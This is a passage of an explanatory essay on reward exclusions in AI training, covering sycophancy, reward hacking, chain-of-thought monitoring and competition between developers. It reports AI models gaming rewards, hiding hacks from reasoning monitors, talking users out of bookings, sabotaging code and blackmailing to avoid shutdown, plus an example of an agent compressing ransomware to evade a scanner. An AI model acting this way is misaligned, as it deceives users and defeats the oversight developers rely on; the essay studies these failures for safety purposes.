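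Nobody has shown that this is why HH did well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a cause within training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test may merely have failed to catch a problem that training had caused. Users may also have liked the flattery from the start, so HH could have won without changing them.

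A developer could tell these explanations apart by giving both groups the same version after the test. If people who had used the flattering version still reacted differently from the others, using it had changed them.

A recent experiment suggests that assistants can have such lasting effects. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break modestly reduced loneliness, and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI. Most participants used AI mainly for productivity, so the effect isn't limited to people who treat a chatbot as a friend. But the experiment didn't compare different versions of an assistant, so it doesn't show that selection made assistants more isolating, or that lonelier users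 give better ratings.

xAI also tested a new model on its users. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company gave preliminary builds to a growing share of users over two weeks and ran blind comparisons, in which people preferred Grok 4.1 to the previous model 64.78% of the time. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports results from a test in which the user suggests a wrong answer. The sycophancy rate was 0.07 for Grok 4, but 0.19 for Grok 4.1 when it reasoned before answering and 0.23 when it didn't. This was despite training meant to reduce sycophancy. However, xAI had also trained the model for style and personality, using other models as judges, and it doesn't say what caused the increase or whether the live comparisons decided which build to release.

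User tests may not favour flattery. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) found that participants in a 1,500-person experiment did not prefer more sycophantic advice, which conflicts with the earlier finding that people rate flattering responses more highly. It also found that leading models were not becoming more sycophantic over time. If the result on preferences is typical, user tests would put less pressure on models to flatter, though they could still favour other effects that bring people back.

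After withdrawing HH, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good. This lets its staff overrule the outer loop. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That could count against flattery that people tire of. It could also lengthen the period over which a version benefits from changing its users, depending on how OpenAI measures satisfaction.

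### Rewards chosen because they predict engagement

A reward for a single reply can still reflect later effects if the developer chose it because it predicts them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot at Meta to produce replies that users would mark with a heart. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. Data on who came back therefore influenced the choice of reward, although it was never used in training.

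The three versions compared differed only in how much weight training gave to hearts. In a live test, the version with the most weight received hearts 28% more often than the one with none. It was also more cheerful, and scored 16% lower on helpfulness. It had learned to say goodbye, because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly when a user's message was unclear.

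Ending conversations early is a poor way to keep users, so this hack seems to come from rewarding single replies and not from the link between hearts and retention. That link is only a correlation. People who already liked the chatbot may have been more likely both to give hearts and to return.

The researchers also used their model for predicting hearts to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot that they had not trained for hearts. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often real users gave hearts. The researchers suggest using such scores, alongside checks on helpfulness and safety, to help decide which versions to release. The model's predictions would then influence both training and release decisions, so an error in them could affect both.

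### Retraining on users' reactions to earlier versions

Some developers repeat the cycle quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model and checks it for regressions. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the method increased the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

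Composer also learned two reward hacks that didn't require changing the users. Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

Cursor's process could still favour changes in users, even without a population of competing models, because each version is nearly the same as the last. A version with a certain habit mostly meets users who have already adapted to it, much as the Q-learning agent that cooperated had usually cooperated on the previous step. For example, if Composer asks many questions, users may learn to write more detailed requests, which makes their later tasks easier. Training could then credit the questions with success that comes from the more detailed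 requests. That change in users would be welcome, but training could reinforce a harmful one in the same way. This is an inference from the simpler experiments, and Jackson and colleagues don't report testing it.

One argument is that reward hacking is harder to hide when the rewards come from real users, because people who are trying to get work done notice when the model fails. This helps catch broken commands and missing edits, but users may not notice a gradual change in their own habits.

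Cursor usually gets feedback within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours to judge a complete result. If a developer trains every action in such a task on that final judgement, the training step itself will include any effect the agent had on the user's expectations along the way.

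## When do capable systems reach the same end by another route?

Even if no outer loop brings an excluded reward back, a system that can no longer raise its score in one way may find another. An assistant that gains nothing by changing its users' opinions might instead put them in a good mood, if cheerful users give higher ratings. Whether this happens depends largely on how the developer blocked the first route.

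### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that when developers ban bad behaviour one kind at a time, an AI system tends to move to a similar behaviour that isn't banned. In its example, a system with the goal of making people happy starts by telling jokes and helping take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers add a large penalty for that. The system moves on to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that isn't on the banned list, and later to paying people to administer heroin. Eventually a correction seems to work, until the system becomes capable enough to think of another option.

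A system has an objective U and a best plan X, which its programmers find unacceptable. They add a penalty P that covers X, so the system now maximises U − P. But X was the best plan because it had features that served U. A similar plan just outside P has most of the same features and avoids the penalty, so it is likely to score highest once the system finds it.

The argument depends on three conditions. First, the system must choose actions for their consequences, or run some other kind of search, so that whatever favoured the forbidden plan also favours similar ones. Second, the setting must be too complicated for the designer to describe all those similar plans. In tic-tac-toe, a ban on the centre square is reliable because anyone can check that no other square works like the centre. Third, the designer must be unable to state exactly what is valuable. Chess is complicated, but winning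 is defined exactly, so nobody needs to keep correcting a chess program's goal.

Khalifa and colleagues' puzzle experiments were closer to tic-tac-toe, because a simple check could find every cheat, and penalties worked well there.

Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame, is an early case of the opposite kind. It used warships as fuel tenders so that damaged ships at the front could trade places with fresh ones at the back. The tournament's organisers changed the rules to slow these swaps down, but Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. For example, a damaged ship could sink itself to avoid making the fleet less agile.

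The Arbital article concludes that designers should specify which strategies a system may use instead of listing the ones it may not. In the comments, Christiano agreed with the basic argument but doubted that sensible developers would build a system that maximises something subject to improvised penalties, which "looks totally doomed". He took the argument as a reason to prefer other designs. The article's author suspected that Christiano's own approval-directed agents would have the same problem once specified in more detail.

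### Learning what a patch was for

Armstrong suggested that a system could learn the purpose behind its patches, the restrictions added after each mistake. He imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, but it then breaks a blue one, and a red one after the owner forbids that too. A better robot would infer from the patches that it shouldn't break vases. Ideally, it would also work out restrictions that nobody had thought to give it. Armstrong left open whether this is possible, and whether the robot might learn to manipulate its owner instead.

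A commenter pointed out that learning favours the intended rule only if that rule is simpler than the alternatives. "Don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. But if a person gives rewards by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be the simplest rule that explains the rewards so far.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried the loosely related idea of telling a model what is wrong with its feedback. The model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. When the answer was wrong, saying so earned 1 point, while agreeing with the user earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was, which the prompt stated each time. After training, the researchers told the model that its evaluator wasn't suggestible at all, a condition that had never appeared in training.

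The model trained with the labels wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without them. If suggestibility was spread evenly over its range, agreeing with a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as correcting it, so the model without labels got no extra reward for checking the sum. The labels let the other model learn how the flaw affected its reward and extrapolate to an evaluator without the flaw. However, this worked in only six of nine training runs, and the developer has to know what the flaw is, as with an exclusion.

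### What an exclusion closes off

A penalty covers only acts that fit its description, so a system can still raise its score by achieving the same result with an act that doesn't fit. An exclusion instead removes a causal path from the score. If the score doesn't depend on a user's real opinions, changing them no longer raises it, even if the system changes them in a way the developer never imagined. But high ratings still raise the score, so the system can still gain from any method that raises ratings through a different causal path.

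In a hypothetical version of the flattery example, a user's rating depends on a report's quality, the user's opinion of its topic and the user's mood. The assistant can write an honest report, argue openly for a view that makes a weaker report look good, covertly promote the same view through its choice of examples, or surround the report with jokes and compliments.

| Reply | Worth as work | Ordinary rating | Rating less a penalty of 7 for open persuasion | Rating with opinions left out | Rating with opinions and mood left out |
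|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Openly persuasive | 4 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Subtly persuasive | 4 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Cheering | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

Ordinary training favours open persuasion. With the penalty, subtle persuasion scores highest, as the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument predicts. If the score leaves out opinions, both kinds of persuasion score 4, but the cheering reply still scores 8 and ranks first. The honest reply ranks first only if the score also leaves out mood.

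In the causal influence diagram, the developer has cut the path from the reply through the user's opinion to the rating, but a path through mood remains because the excluded channel was defined too narrowly. A path can also reappear after the developer has cut it, as happened with MONA when approval came to depend on outcomes.

Williams and colleagues list several weaknesses in human feedback. People's emotions, beliefs and preferences can change, and people see only part of what an AI system does. An exclusion that covers one of these weaknesses does not automatically cover the others.

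In one of their simulated settings, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, training found a route that involves the user's mood. A user asks whether to try something risky, such as online gambling. Users who go ahead have a good time and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. This route also passes through the user's opinion of gambling, so a score that left opinions out would close it. A compliment would affect the user's mood more directly.

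A developer can widen the exclusion to include the user's mood, but some people use an assistant to cheer themselves up, and for them a better mood is part of the task. If the score excludes every effect that passes through the user, there may be nothing left to train on, as happened in Sahbane and colleagues' betting game.

### Safeguards that taught subtler manipulation

Williams and colleagues also tested safeguards that left the reward for manipulation in place. In each round of training, the model learned from the conversations that simulated users liked most and least. As one safeguard, a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read these conversations and removed those in which the assistant behaved harmfully.

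The researchers tried four versions of this filter. One used a general instruction to look for harm, another used a written set of principles, and a third rated harm on a five-point scale. The fourth kept the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking task, the model's booking attempts always failed, and users gave it worse ratings if it admitted this. With a filter, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Even with the filter in place, users still gave the model better ratings for avoiding the bad news.

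A score computed as though the user knew the booking had failed would remove the reward for both tricks. The experiments didn't test this. Williams and colleagues mention path-specific objectives as one proposed remedy, but doubt that any existing proposal is enough without unrealistic assumptions.

The filter failed differently when the model acted as a therapist or discussed politics. It removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to be consistently harmful from the remaining borderline ones. The nearest-unblocked-strategy argument doesn't fully explain this, because the model returned to behaviour the filter had blocked instead of adopting behaviour the filter narrowly allowed.

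Another safeguard was to mix ordinary safety training data into each round. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy task. But it improved the model's results on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was solved.

Withholding information from the model didn't reliably protect susceptible users either. In the main experiments, a short profile suggested which users were gullible. In one variation, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned which colour indicated susceptibility. In another, susceptible and other users began with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

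### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any released model.

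Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that during training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

As a rough calculation, suppose the model produced 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them silent. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking did, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. Openly discussed hacks would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, much less than the drop in hacking-related terms suggests.

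Hacking still earned reward in this run, but mentioning it incurred a penalty. The smallest change that avoided the penalty was to hack without saying so. Training could have produced this change by making such mentions rarer while continuing to reinforce the hacks, without the model deciding to hide anything.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. It is weaker evidence that the penalty increased hacking, which might have risen anyway because hacks were earning reward.

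Such accidents don't always do this much damage. OpenAI and Anthropic have also graded written reasoning by mistake. OpenAI analysed its own case and argued that the reasoning was still useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with that analysis.

### Motives that training didn't reward

Excluding a channel changes what training rewards, but a model may already have a reason to influence that channel. It may have learned that reason from human writing during pretraining, or from rewards on other tasks.

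Training removes a habit only if the habit lowers the score. In the table, a model that starts with a habit of subtle persuasion would gradually lose it once the score leaves opinions out, because persuasion scores 4 and honest work scores 6. But if the model could slip its views into a report without making the report worse, reports with and without them would both score 6, and the habit could survive. A habit could also survive if it appears only in situations that training doesn't include.

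In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested whether finished models bring habits of specification gaming to new tasks. In one of their eight settings, a model handles customer service and is supposed to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. They measured how much more often it withheld the link from angry customers than from friendly ones. In another, the model sorts a user's email and may hide a colleague's suggestion to replace it with a better email assistant. The models received no training reward for either behavior in these tests.

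Every leading model the researchers tested exploited its instructions or scoring at least sometimes in most of the settings. The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, including mathematics and programming. This training increased the rate of exploitation by between 32% and 170%. The increase averaged 301% across the pairs in the coding settings but only 43% in the others, so the behavior spread less to tasks unlike those in training. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat.

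Reward hacking can also spread from tasks where it does minor harm to tasks where it does serious harm. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained a model on examples of the minor kind, and its rate of successful hacking on the seriously harmful tasks rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably helped the habit carry over.

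Evidence on whether reward hacking leads to other bad behaviour is less consistent. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports an Anthropic study in which models that learned to hack also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback stopped this in casual chats but not on more complex tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the experiment with open models. These models consistently learned to hack, but showed wider misbehaviour on only some tests.

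*Why do models task game* found that models that cheat more as agents also tend to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a program that doesn't exist. This could mean that some models have a general tendency to bluff, or that some developers put less effort into preventing either behaviour. The study treats the correlation as only weak evidence for a general tendency.

Other bad behaviour has no obvious connection to a score. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested leading models in high-stakes scenarios and found cases where they sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled data. In earlier tests, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. These tests show that models can behave this way, but not how often they do in ordinary use.

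### How firmly other motives must hold

Where an exclusion can't remove a reason to do harm, a developer may have to rely on the system's own reluctance to do it. In an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines how strong that reluctance must be. He is especially interested in *non-consequentialist* motives, which concern the action itself and not its results. An agent with this kind of motive to avoid lying won't lie now, even if telling the truth will lead it to tell five lies later.

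Carlsmith thinks short-sighted systems could do a lot of useful work, including safety research and watching for suspicious behaviour. But he expects people to want some systems that pursue results over years, and such goals give a system a reason to seek power. A reluctance to lie then acts like a ban, and the system might look for a way to gain power without technically lying. That search would test the exact boundaries of its idea of a lie. Carlsmith considers the danger greatest when a system has many routes to power, so he also wants to limit the options available in its environment.

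If the reluctance is too weak, a large enough gain will outweigh it, but an absolute reluctance may make the system too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith's best guess is that the reluctance should have a large but finite weight.

However, he thinks they need to hold only in the dangerous situations that the system actually meets, not in every imaginable one. He imagines an AI system that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some strange cases. The system is still safe if none of those cases comes up when it matters. Similarly, an image classifier can be reliable without having exactly the human concept of a cat. It would need a much closer match if someone asked it to produce the most catlike image possible.

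This argument is strongest if the situations a system meets don't depend on what it wants. A system with a strong reason to gain power may actively search for actions that count as schmonest but not honest, and so find the cases where the two differ. Even an incomplete exclusion could help, because a system with less to gain has less reason to search, and an imperfect motive may then be enough. Carlsmith himself considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to turn down opportunities for power.

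### Does the problem grow with capability?

If the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument is right, problems should increase as systems become able to think of more options. The evidence from 2026 that reward hacking becomes more sophisticated is stronger than the evidence that it becomes more frequent.

In his review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero finds that hacks have become more elaborate as models have improved, and that agents often escalate when developers block an easier method. When the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, their agents tried to get the same result with other commands. Models have also sometimes got past the restrictions or monitoring meant to contain them.

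Rogero calls the results on how often more capable models cheat mixed. One comparison found that more capable models generally cheated more, with the GPT models as an exception. Another found the same pattern with the Claude models as the exception, and a third found that more capable models cheated less. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model the evaluator METR had tested on its main set of software tasks.

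A more capable model may cheat less on a given test because it can solve more of the problems honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that some models that don't hack standard tasks do hack harder versions. If developers give better models harder work, the overall rate of hacking could stay the same or rise even while it falls on each fixed set of tasks.

More reasoning doesn't reliably reduce exploitation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues let six models reason either a little or a lot before acting. All six exploited the settings more often with more reasoning, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced exploitation. Forbidding specific exploits, or giving the model a way to give up on an impossible task, substantially reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it.

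The carry-over from other tasks may also grow with capability. In the experiment with minor-harm hacks, the habit spread more in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. But this is only one pair of models, and they differ in more than capability.

None of these studies measures how exclusions hold up as models improve. In principle, if the score really ignores a channel, even a more capable system can't use that channel to raise its score. But a more capable system is more likely to find any way to influence the score that the developer left open. If a developer tests the exclusion of opinions on a weak assistant, honest work might score highest simply because the assistant hasn't yet learned how to cheer people up.

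## What does competition between developers do to such exclusions?

An exclusion protects people only if developers use it, and a developer that uses one may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Exclusions usually lower the scores that buyers see, even when they make a system better at what buyers want.

### Why the better system can look worse

Let U be the measured score, such as the average user rating. Ordinary training searches for the policy with the highest U. Training with an exclusion searches for the policy with the highest value of a different score, V. If both searches succeed, then

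U(policy that maximises V) ≤ U(policy that maximises U),

because no policy can beat the maximum of U. In the flattery example, the ordinary assistant gets a 9 for work worth 4, while the assistant trained with the exclusion gets a 6 for work worth 6. MONA's agents likewise earned less measured reward than ordinary agents but did the real task better.

Training rarely reaches the maximum possible score, so an exclusion could occasionally raise the measured score by making a task easier to learn. But Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary training "almost by definition".

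Buyers mostly compare systems by benchmarks and trial use, which tend to have the same flaws as the training reward. A coding benchmark counts passed tests, and a blind comparison counts which reply people liked. The MONA researchers described a fault that could escape both. Ordinary training might teach a coding model to leave out error checks because programs run faster without them. When the programs later fail, the customer assumes that nobody can anticipate everything. A developer could discover the fault by also training a model with MONA and finding that its code caused fewer bugs, but would have to pay for that second model before learning whether it was worth it.

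### A game with two developers

In an invented example, two developers compete for sales worth 10 points, and each decides whether to keep an exclusion. If they make the same choice, they get 5 points each. If only one drops the exclusion, its product scores higher on benchmarks and wins 8 of the 10 points. But each product without the exclusion later causes failures, and the public blames the whole industry, so each developer loses 2 points for each such product.

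| A developer's choice | Its payoff if the rival keeps the exclusion | Its payoff if the rival drops the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the exclusion | 5 | 0 |
| Drop the exclusion | 6 | 1 |

A developer that drops the exclusion gains 3 points from extra sales and loses 2, whatever its rival does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both developers therefore drop the exclusion and get 1 point each, although they would have got 5 each if both had kept it.

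The result changes if enough buyers can predict the failures. Let v be the share of buyers who can tell which product works better, and suppose their purchases split 8 to 2 in favour of the product with the exclusion. A developer that drops the exclusion then gains only 3 − 6v in sales. If v is more than one sixth, this gain is less than the cost of 2, and each developer does better by keeping the exclusion.

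Liability makes a developer pay for harm to its users as well. In this game, any expected payment above 1 point makes dropping the exclusion a bad choice. But the expected payment depends on how often victims can trace the harm to how the developer trained the system. If they succeed one time in ten, damages have to exceed 10 points, which is more than the whole market is worth.

A shared rule helps only if someone enforces it. If developers only promise each other to keep the exclusion, each still gains by breaking the promise. A regulator could change this by inspecting how developers train their systems and barring violators from selling them.

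The developers might also enforce the rule themselves if they compete repeatedly. Suppose each keeps the exclusion until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. Let δ be the value of a point in the next round relative to a point now. Keeping the exclusion is worth 5 points in every round, while dropping it is worth 6 now and 1 in every later round. Keeping it is at least as good if

5/(1 − δ) ≥ 6 + δ/(1 − δ),

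which is true when δ is at least 0.2. A developer that expects to win the race outright in the next round might care less about the future than that.

This arrangement also requires each developer to notice when the other breaks the rule, but training happens in private. One participant in the MONA discussion suggested that developers disclose enough about their methods for outsiders to recognise failures caused by long-horizon training. A MONA researcher replied that this would probably require drastically more transparency, which would conflict with security and commercial secrecy unless only a few people received the information.

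In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and his co-authors apply similar reasoning to the race to build AI agents. They argue that competition between companies and between countries favors more autonomous systems, and that global coordination is the only solution. They hope a safer design with many of the same benefits would make coordination easier. In the game, such a design would reduce the 3 points of sales that a developer gains by dropping the exclusion.

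More than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including senior executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement was about the pace of development, not exclusions, but in both cases a company that acts alone gives up something its rivals keep.

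### Do systems that act always win?

The writer Gwern Branwen argued more generally in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that any design that holds a system back from acting or planning will lose to designs that don't. A *tool AI* gives people information and leaves the action to them, as a navigation app does, while an *agent AI* acts for itself.

Gwern's economic argument is about delay. Suppose people account for a share h of the time a process takes, and AI makes the rest s times faster. The whole process speeds up by a factor of

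1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If people's work takes up half the time in a process, even a perfect AI could make it at most twice as fast. A trading firm that kept people in the process this way would lose to one that let its program trade alone.

People also become less useful for checking programs' decisions. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked from the program's suggestions. According to Gwern, from around 2007 human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

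Gwern also argues that agents become better even at answering questions. A system that can choose its actions can decide which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. In statistical experiments, shifting effort toward the most uncertain options can be at least 50% more efficient than dividing it evenly. An agent can also do whatever a tool can, since it can answer questions and take no other action. So the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help.

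These arguments don't apply equally to all exclusions. The argument about delay applies to systems that wait for a person's approval before they act. MONA and path-specific objectives need an overseer or a baseline during training, but the finished agent can act at full speed. The argument about learning applies more strongly to MONA, which prevents an agent from discovering a good strategy by seeing how it turns out.

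Bengio and colleagues respond to the worry that a system without goals couldn't compete. In their design, the Predictor has no preferences about outcomes, but the code around it can still search databases, run simulations and gather information. The Predictor may use the results only to answer the current question more accurately. If a learned component chooses which tools to use, developers should judge that component by how much it improves the Predictor's accuracy on the training objective, not by its effects on the world.

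This answers part of Gwern's argument about learning, since a system can choose data and decide how long to think without having preferences about what happens afterwards. It doesn't show that the design would perform as well as an ordinary agent, and Bengio and colleagues leave designing a full agent to later work. Customers who want an agent could build one by repeatedly asking the Predictor what to do next and telling it what happened. The earlier Scientist AI paper treats this as a form of misuse that needs guardrails, security and law.

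Another reply is that the two kinds of system specialise instead of competing. Training a model to predict a large, fixed body of data produces a lot of ability for the computing power used, so even an agent may get most of its intellectual ability from a large predictive model. If that is right, a developer could exclude real-world consequences from most of the training with little competitive disadvantage. Competition would then mainly affect the much smaller amount of training that turns the model into an agent.

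Rohin Shah's exchange with Richard Ngo about myopic training includes a defense of planning under an overseer. Nobody can wait a hundred years to find out whether an action was good, so whichever training method the developer uses, someone has to forecast the results of very long plans. An overseer consisting of a person helped by AI systems that debate each action may be slower than the agent but more capable, as Shah hoped. The agent could then surpass people without surpassing its overseer, and customers would still value its speed.

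Ngo doubted that developers would accept the burden of predicting the consequences of every action. Doing so is a bigger disadvantage when actual results are quick and easy to obtain. The disadvantage should be greatest in programming, where automatic tests return results within minutes, and smallest in work such as long-term policy advice, where ordinary training would also have to rely on forecasts.

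### What developers do now

Even Farquhar and colleagues, who invented MONA, advise against using it on today's systems and recommend monitoring first. They also give an example of how monitoring could stop working. Suppose a developer trains an agent to make money using a computer, and the agent discovers that it can do so by sending out ransomware. A basic scanner for malicious code catches it. If the developer then uses the scanner's warnings as a penalty in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. An agent trained with MONA would have no reason to learn this, because its overseer would see no benefit in compressing the code.

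The MONA researchers think developers may need MONA once agents can copy themselves, spread too widely to correct, or actively resist correction. But a developer that waits until then will probably find that its first attempt works badly, because providing good approval takes practice, according to the researchers. They also said that a company fixing one failure at a time may not notice that long-horizon training is the common cause. Each fix looks easier than adopting a new training method, so a company under competitive pressure may keep putting off the change.

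A commenter asked why companies weren't already using MONA if it worked. Shah declined to speculate in public, but said he didn't assume AI companies had already found every available improvement. By then the core team had moved on to other projects. They had tried more realistic tasks early on, but found it hard to get even ordinary multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. They expected that this had since become easier.

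Developers continue to train agents on the final results of long tasks, as T1's developers did in 2026. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, attributes the push toward agents to business sense and user demand. The page is part of a campaign against building such systems, but companies that sell agents would probably agree on this point.

Some customers do have reason to pay for work they can check. They resemble the share v of customers in the game who can tell which product works better. Elicit, which makes an AI research tool for high-stakes decisions, was founded on the idea of rewarding models for the quality of each reasoning step, not just the final answer. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, Elicit's founders expected this to make results more consistent, more reliable and easier to follow. But rewarding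 each step doesn't by itself limit an agent's horizon.

### Keeping written reasoning out of training

Several developers say they try to exclude a model's written reasoning from grading during reinforcement learning. If the wording of that reasoning doesn't affect the reward, the model gains nothing by making it look innocent, so developers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. The exclusion isn't complete, because rewards for the final answer still strengthen whatever reasoning led to it.

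OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) shows what developers give up by keeping this exclusion. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.) The researchers had a second model read an agent's reasoning for signs of cheating, and made its verdict part of the agent's reward. A small amount of this training made agents both more capable and better behaved. With too much, they learned to hide their intentions and still cheated at a significant rate.

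Because it is hard to tell when a model has started hiding its intentions, the researchers suggest that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not training strongly on the model's reasoning. A developer that does this gives up an immediate improvement to avoid damage it might not be able to see. A rival that does train strongly on the reasoning could have the better product for a while, and its model's reasoning would also look cleaner.

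OpenAI has stated its policy most clearly. After discovering that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning, it wrote in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), "We still aim to avoid grading model CoTs during RL training", and said it was improving its internal processes. This is a statement of intent, so OpenAI remains free to change its policy. Google has cited its own accident, in which a penalty reached a model's reasoning, to explain why it doesn't penalise models' reasoning. Anthropic addressed the question when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but apparently not in the system card (the safety report) for Opus 4.5.

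In 2025, more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta jointly warned that developers could soon lose the ability to monitor models' reasoning, VentureBeat reported. The warning didn't bind any company, but it made the danger common knowledge across the industry, so a company that openly started training models to produce nicer-looking reasoning would find it harder to claim it didn't know the risk.

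The known failures were accidents, not decisions to gain an advantage. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and that this was at least its second such incident. Competition could still make accidents more likely. The paper raises the concern that human oversight will decrease as developers hand more of their work to AI systems that may be careless or untrustworthy.

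It's hard to tell how much damage these accidents did. OpenAI's analysis of its own case was reassuring but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's reviewer judged that the analysis removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused. Companies that investigate and publish their mistakes also look worse than companies that never check. If customers or regulators punish disclosure more than silence, a voluntary rule will be harder to maintain.

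A developer could also weaken the exclusion without openly abandoning it. Some safety training rewards a model for reasoning about the rules it should follow, and studying whether this also teaches the model to hide things takes a lot of extra work. Until someone does that work, the developer can truthfully say it knows of no direct pressure on the model to hide its reasoning, and outsiders may conclude that its training puts no pressure on the reasoning at all.

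Even developers that keep the exclusion perfectly may lose its benefits. Guan, Wang and colleagues warned in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) that different training methods, different data or larger models could make reasoning harder to monitor. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), they called such monitoring an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy and released most of their test data, which gives other developers and outsiders a way to check for deterioration. A company might also switch to a design that does more of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. It could then keep its promise not to grade written reasoning, but doing so would protect very little.

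Farquhar and colleagues connect this exclusion to the optimisation horizon. They conclude from their loan experiment that developers who train against a monitor shouldn't use a full horizon unless they accept encoded reasoning.

### Laws that prohibit manipulation

A law can apply to all competitors at once. Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that harmfully exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

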